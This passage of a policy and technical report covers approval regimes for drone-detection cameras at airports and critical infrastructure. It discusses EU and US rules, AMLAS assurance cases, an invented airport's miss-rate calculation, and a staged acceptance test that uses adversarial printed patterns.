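The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) could bring these separate efforts together. The Commission intends to develop a harmonised test method through a follow-up project, Courageous2, and to recommend voluntary performance requirements for counter-drone systems.

The plan also includes a certification scheme, for which EASA is to develop safety criteria. Their stated purpose is to ensure that counter-drone measures don't endanger aviation, as a jammer could by interfering with an aircraft's navigation. A passive camera emits nothing, so it could easily meet the criteria even if it missed a patterned drone. A certificate under this scheme therefore wouldn't necessarily show that a system detects drones well.

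The testing programme planned at an expanded EU counter-drone centre is more relevant to detection, and its first round is to focus on critical infrastructure. The European Commission will also offer willing member states a plan for stress tests of critical sites against drone intrusion. Either could include adversarial patterns, although the plan doesn't mention them in describing these tests.

EU law on critical entities requires member states to assess risks and identify the organisations that provide essential services. The Commission will add non-binding guidelines on measures against drones. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will impose cybersecurity requirements on most drones sold in the EU. These may make legitimate drones harder to hijack, but they can't stop an intruder from putting an adversarial pattern on a drone.

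In the United States, several bodies are working towards lists of approved equipment. AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report* reports that an advisory committee recommended that the FAA and other agencies develop minimum performance standards, protocols for testing at airports and a list of approved equipment that is updated as technology changes. These recommendations created no duty for airports.

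The FAA's *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* lists best practices, updated in June 2025, for airports submitting a drone detection system to the agency's review of equipment and structures. That review looks for obstructions and interference with aviation, so a system could pass even if it missed every drone carrying an adversarial pattern.

The military has gone further with standardised tests. A Pentagon task force published guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The task force also runs an online marketplace where government users can buy validated equipment, according to ExecutiveGov. A civilian buyer might treat a listing as a useful sign, but should ask which conditions the validation covered.

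The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, allows trained state and local police officers to disable threatening drones, but only with equipment on a federal list. The Act doesn't seem to limit which cameras a power station may buy.

Public agencies that receive federal counter-drone grants can get technical help from NUSTL before they apply, before they buy and after delivery. The best time to ask about adversarial patterns is before the purchase, while the agency can still require a test in the contract.

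## What an approval regime for critical sites would need

Whoever approves a detection system has to base one decision on many kinds of evidence, from tests with doctored images to unannounced test flights. Safety engineers often do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. A good assurance case also lists the remaining doubts.

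### What safety engineering provides

The University of York developed a method called AMLAS for building such arguments about learned models. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Engineers first decide what the wider system needs from the model, then turn this into measurable requirements. The remaining stages cover data, training, verification of the finished model and installation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

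The order matters because a detector's requirements should follow from the job it has to do. In one of the York examples, a car's detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The engineers therefore require its bounding boxes to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. If another component provides a backup, the detector's requirements can be less strict.

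AMLAS deals mainly with accidents. It treats adversarial behaviour as one of several sources of faulty input, and some of its reasoning fails against an intruder. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector falls short of its required 80% accuracy in some frames, and the car compensates by using the majority result from several consecutive frames. That works when errors are scattered, but not when an adversarial pattern causes misses in many consecutive frames. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so a site has to justify its radar, alarm rule and operators separately.

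### A case for an invented airport

The airport in this example is invented, and its limits don't come from any standard or published case. It has a radar and a camera with the 2-degree zoom lens used in earlier examples. Every lasting radar track goes to an operator unless the camera identifies the object as a bird.

The airport claims that, in daylight with at least 2 kilometres of visibility, an operator accepts an alarm before a small quadcopter comes within 600 metres of the runway. This must happen in at least 90% of encounters, even if the drone carries an adversarial pattern. The system may raise at most three false alarms a day.

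The assumed intruder flies one drone, knows the detector's inner workings, and has filmed the approach from a public road with the same kind of camera the detector uses. The intruder can cover the whole drone with a printed pattern but can't interfere with the radar or the airport's network. Because the intruder would choose the most favourable route and time, the 90% requirement has to be met for each approach route and each kind of daylight, not just on average.

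Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking limits like these from an existing system, from standards, or from people who understand the site. Current standards give no usable miss rate for patterned drones, so this airport would have to start from how well its guards perform now and how much damage a missed drone could do.

The airport can now work out how often the camera may mistake a patterned drone for a bird. Suppose that the radar tracks 95% of drones in time and that operators accept 98% of the alerts they receive about real drones. If the camera wrongly clears a share b of the tracked drones, the requirement is

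0.95 × (1 − b) × 0.98 ≥ 0.90,

so b can be at most 3.3%. The airport rounds this down to 3%. The calculation doesn't assume that the components fail independently, as long as the tester measures each rate only on the drones that got through the previous step.

Missing a drone entirely does less harm under this alarm rule, because the track still goes to the operator. If the airport required the camera to confirm every drone, the 3.3% would have to cover all of the detector's misses, which is far harder. The bird check also has to work on real birds. If birds set off the radar 40 times a day, the camera must clear at least 37 of those detections to stay within three false alarms.

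| Part of the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The radar tracks at least 95% of drones in time | Flights along the expected routes | An intruder may find another route |
| The camera wrongly clears at most 3% of tracked drones | Flights with printed patterns in the worst conditions found | Someone may compute a stronger pattern |
| Operators accept at least 98% of alerts about real drones | Unannounced flights and replays on several shifts | Performance may drop during a week of heavy bird migration |
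| The system raises at most three false alarms a day | Several weeks of recordings in each season | The next year may bring different birds |
| The installed detector is the one tested | Checks of the model file and settings | Someone may change a setting between checks |

The operators' figure needs particular care because of automation bias, which Hawkins and colleagues mention. This is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An operator who sees the label "bird" flicker on the screen may dismiss a real drone even though the software hasn't cleared it.

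A certified guarantee could support the second row only in the narrow cases described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues add that proving a result holds under pixel changes of less than 0.06 gives little indication of how the detector performs in rain.

The largest doubt concerns conditions the claim doesn't cover, because an intruder can come at night or in fog. Hawkins and colleagues require a system to monitor the assumptions behind its approval while it runs. At this airport, light and visibility sensors could do this. When either reading fell outside the approved range, the software would stop the camera from clearing any tracks and send them all to the operator. False alarms would rise, so the airport would need extra staff at those times.

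### An acceptance test in four stages

The four stages below are a proposal, with cheap tests first so that a poor detector fails before anyone pays for a hundred flights.

The tester starts with digital screening, using several attacks to compute patterns. Some patterns are meant to hide the drone and others to make it look like a bird, and the tester designs some of them to defeat any defence the supplier has added. Testing with only one attack can make a vulnerable model look immune. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, five versions of an attack on one segmentation model, all limited to printable designs, succeeded in between zero and 14.7% of the same 368 attackable cases. The version that never succeeded tried to make the model mislabel every pixel in the image, a common aim in earlier patch research.

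Approval stops at this stage if the supplier refuses access to the model. It also stops if a plain panel makes the detector classify more than 3% of drones as birds and a few flights confirm the problem, because an intruder then wouldn't need a computed pattern. If every attack fails, even against a detector known to be vulnerable, the tester has to repair the attacks before drawing any conclusion.

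A detector shouldn't be rejected only because a computed pattern often fools it, since many patterns lost much of their effect once printed. At this point the supplier can either improve the detector or let the pattern be tested in the flights.

In the second stage, the tester runs the most effective patterns in simulation across a range of distances, angles, lighting conditions and airframes. Testing more airframes can reduce uncertainty more than testing more images of the same ones. In the decal study, uncertainty about the attack's success was greatest at the lowest altitudes, where the three test vehicles differed most from one another, even though that altitude band had the most attackable cases (680).

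The tester must first compare simulated bare drones with real recordings from the site. If the results clearly disagree, or the simulator can't reproduce failures already seen at the site, approval stops until someone corrects the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a test environment represents the real one but don't develop that part of the argument, so the airport would need the paired trials described earlier. Approval also stops if the sweep shows that the camera often dismisses bare drones as birds under the approved conditions. The airport could exclude those conditions from its claim, but it would then need another way to guard the runway when they occur.

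The third stage is physical trials. Some flights test the conditions where the simulation predicts the greatest weakness, and others test conditions drawn at random from the whole approved range. The tester draws the random conditions only after the supplier has delivered the final version, so that nobody can tune the detector to them. Some flights should also go slightly beyond the approved range, because the only physical success in the decal study occurred at a shorter distance than those simulated.

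For the worst combination of route and light, the airport needs about 100 flights without a wrongly cleared drone to support its 3% limit. A single failure raises the upper bound to 4.7% and stops approval. The tester shouldn't keep flying until the rate looks better, because a detector given repeated attempts will eventually pass by luck. Approval also stops if the camera clears a patterned drone under randomly chosen conditions where the simulation predicted no problem, because the simulator has missed a weakness. The tester then has to repeat the second stage before trusting the simulator's choice of flights.

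The last stage tests the installed system with its real operators. In what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the new system runs beside the old one for several weeks without setting off alarms. Approval stops if the system would have raised more than three false alarms a day. Testers then fly patterned drones unannounced during ordinary shifts.

To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 10% of drones, the airport can allow at most four misses in 100 independent flights. A system with a true miss rate of 5% meets the limit but would fail this test more often than not, while one with a 2% rate would pass about 95% of the time. The radar's allowance of 5% is therefore too high in practice, and the airport should either buy a better radar or plan more flights.

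### Who runs the tests

According to Hawkins and colleagues, the more critical a model is, the more independent its testers should be. Independence can mean separate test data, teams or organisations. An airport needs a separate organisation, preferably chosen by the approving authority, because a supplier that chooses its own tester can look for a lenient one. Defense Daily's *FAA Committee Recommends Federal Government Create List Of Approved CUAS Technologies* says the FAA and its federal partners are best placed to coordinate evaluation and approval in the United States. They would still need a laboratory that can compute strong attacks, because computing these takes different skills from running flight trials.

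That laboratory needs the complete model, including its learned weights and any added defence. Suppliers may fear that a copy will leak, but if the tester worked on the supplier's premises, the supplier's staff might see the patterns and train the detector on them. It would be better to keep the model on an isolated machine in a third party's laboratory and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The airport can later check that the installed model has the same code.

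The test patterns have to stay secret. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who see the test data are likely to find ways around those examples without solving the general problem. A supplier whose detector fails still needs help to improve it, so the tester could hand over one pattern that fooled it and keep the rest secret. The tester would then stop using that pattern in approval tests and compute new ones for the next attempt.

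Sites also need a way to warn one another. An airport that discovers its system missed a drone could send the recording, the model version and the conditions to a national authority. The authority would tell other sites using the same version what to do, perhaps to stop letting the camera clear radar tracks, without giving them the pattern or the conditions in which it worked. The airport shouldn't automatically lose its approval for reporting a miss, or few sites would report any.

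A Department of Homeland Security (2026) rule contains a blunter version of this warning system. State and local police and prisons in the United States that do counter-drone work must immediately stop using a listed system if an emergency notice suspends it, for example because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. Switching off a camera at an airport could leave the site worse protected, so a notice about a pattern should specify a fallback.

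### The cost of secrecy

Secrecy protects sites, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Quaranta's thesis contains duplicated figures, and Woo and Lee's physical results overlap with those of Du and colleagues. Readers can spot this only because the works are public. An approving official who saw such results in a confidential file might have accepted them without question.

Secrecy can also hide a weak test. Under the Department of Homeland Security's rule, the responsible agencies publish their list of authorised systems on an interagency portal. Listing matters because the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), authorises police agencies to use the radio frequencies that listed systems need. People without access to such a portal can't tell which products are listed or whether the tests were demanding.

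An approving authority could publish the method, the number of flights and attacks, the kinds of control used and the overall upper bound on the miss rate. It would withhold the patterns, the model and the results for each route and lighting condition, which an intruder could use to choose when to come. A second cleared laboratory could recheck a random sample of approvals using the complete files. This would catch some errors, but only a few people would examine the evidence, and they might share blind spots.

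### When the airport has to test again

An approval applies to one version of the system in the conditions tested. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every later update. The airport could also let each approval lapse after a year. Under the Department of Homeland Security's rule, operating plans for fixed sites last at most 365 days before the agency must submit a renewal.

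| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Which patterns work | Digital attacks on the new version, then flights with the most effective patterns |
| Different camera or lens | Size of the drone in pixels, image processing | Flights in the worst conditions and the false-alarm count |
| New drone type | Shape, radar echo, radio signals | Flights with the bare drone, then with patterns computed for its airframe |
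| Change of season | Birds, height of the sun, background | False-alarm count, plus flights if the light is outside the tested range |
| Reported miss | Perhaps nothing, if the original test overlooked the weakness | A reconstruction of the encounter, then every stage it calls into question |

Model updates will probably cause the most arguments. The Department of Homeland Security's rule requires a new evaluation when a change may alter a listed system's capabilities, but exempts minor updates that don't affect its performance. That distinction is hard to apply to a learned detector, because a retrained model can find ordinary drones as well as before and still be vulnerable to different patterns, which nobody can know without attacking it. Every model update should therefore trigger at least the digital stage.

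The US rule wouldn't necessarily require a camera detector at the invented airport to be evaluated before it went into service. The rule doesn't apply to detection by cameras, infrared, microphones or radar that police can already use lawfully without the special powers it regulates.

New drone types appear too often to test each one fully. *Securing Critical Infrastructure from Drones* (gHale, 2026) describes a team at Rowan University that has to record a separate radio signature for each of dozens of types. The team plans weekly flights with different drones and wants recordings in both rain and sunshine. An airport could limit retests to types that appear in its own records or sell widely in the region, although a determined intruder could choose a rare model because it was left out of the retests.

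After a reported miss, the airport should save the recordings from all sensors and stop the camera from clearing tracks until the cause is known. If guards recover the drone, they should photograph its surface before anyone cleans or dismantles it. A reconstruction with a bare drone, a control and the recovered surface would show whether the pattern contributed to the miss.

### Should the money go to patterns or ordinary misses?

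Many site managers would object to spending money on this. Radio-silent drones, birds and bad weather cause misses without an adversarial pattern, and no publicly documented intrusion seems to have involved one. The thermal detectors described earlier missed over 40% of drones with no attacker present. In a DroneShield survey of 23 operators, summarised in UAS Magazine's *New Dronesheild report finds gaps in counter-drone readiness at airports, critical infrastructure*, many complained of inadequate detection and limited legal authority. DroneShield sells counter-drone equipment, so it has an interest in reporting inadequate detection, but the result is plausible.

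The usual reply is that approval concerns deliberate intruders, who look for whatever weakness remains. Incident counts are weak evidence about them. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* reports more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace at venues in US World Cup host cities by 20 June 2026. That figure includes only drones that somebody noticed, and doesn't show how many pilots meant harm. According to Science|Business, the EU's action plan is meant to protect critical infrastructure from hostile actors, after drones caused disruption near airports and military sites in Denmark, Germany and other countries in 2025.

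This reply is a good reason to judge spending by the number of deliberate intruders it would stop, but it doesn't establish that patterns should come first. Suppose a site can afford one of two improvements. Better sensors for bad weather and silent drones would reduce the miss rate for all deliberate intruders by 15 percentage points. A more robust detector would reduce it by 30 points, but only for those who use patterns. If s is the share of intruders who use them, the robust detector stops more intruders only when

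30 × s > 15,

or when more than half of them carry a pattern. If the better sensors didn't help against patterned drones at all, the threshold would fall to a third. Both seem well above any likely value of s today, because flying a preprogrammed route without a radio link is much easier than computing and printing a pattern that works.

Intruders adapt, so the share could rise once a site has closed the easier gaps. That favours spending most of the money on ordinary misses first, but still running the cheap digital tests on every model update. Physical trials with patterns deserve a larger share of the budget at sites where the camera can cancel an alarm. Changing the alarm rule may still be better value than either improvement.

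Better evidence could change this judgement. A site could give several skilled red teams the same budget and a free choice of method, then record what they choose and how often they succeed. If most of them get through by switching off the radio and flying low, the money should go to fixing those gaps. If they start to choose adversarial patterns once the gaps are fixed, s has risen and more of the money should go to testing against patterns.

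The site also needs matched flights to measure how much fog, radio silence, a plain panel and a computed pattern each add to its miss rate. It also needs to know the cost of reducing each effect. Inspecting recovered drones would show whether real intruders have begun to use patterns. Finding few patterned drones would be only weak reassurance, because most of the drones that guards recover are ones they detected.
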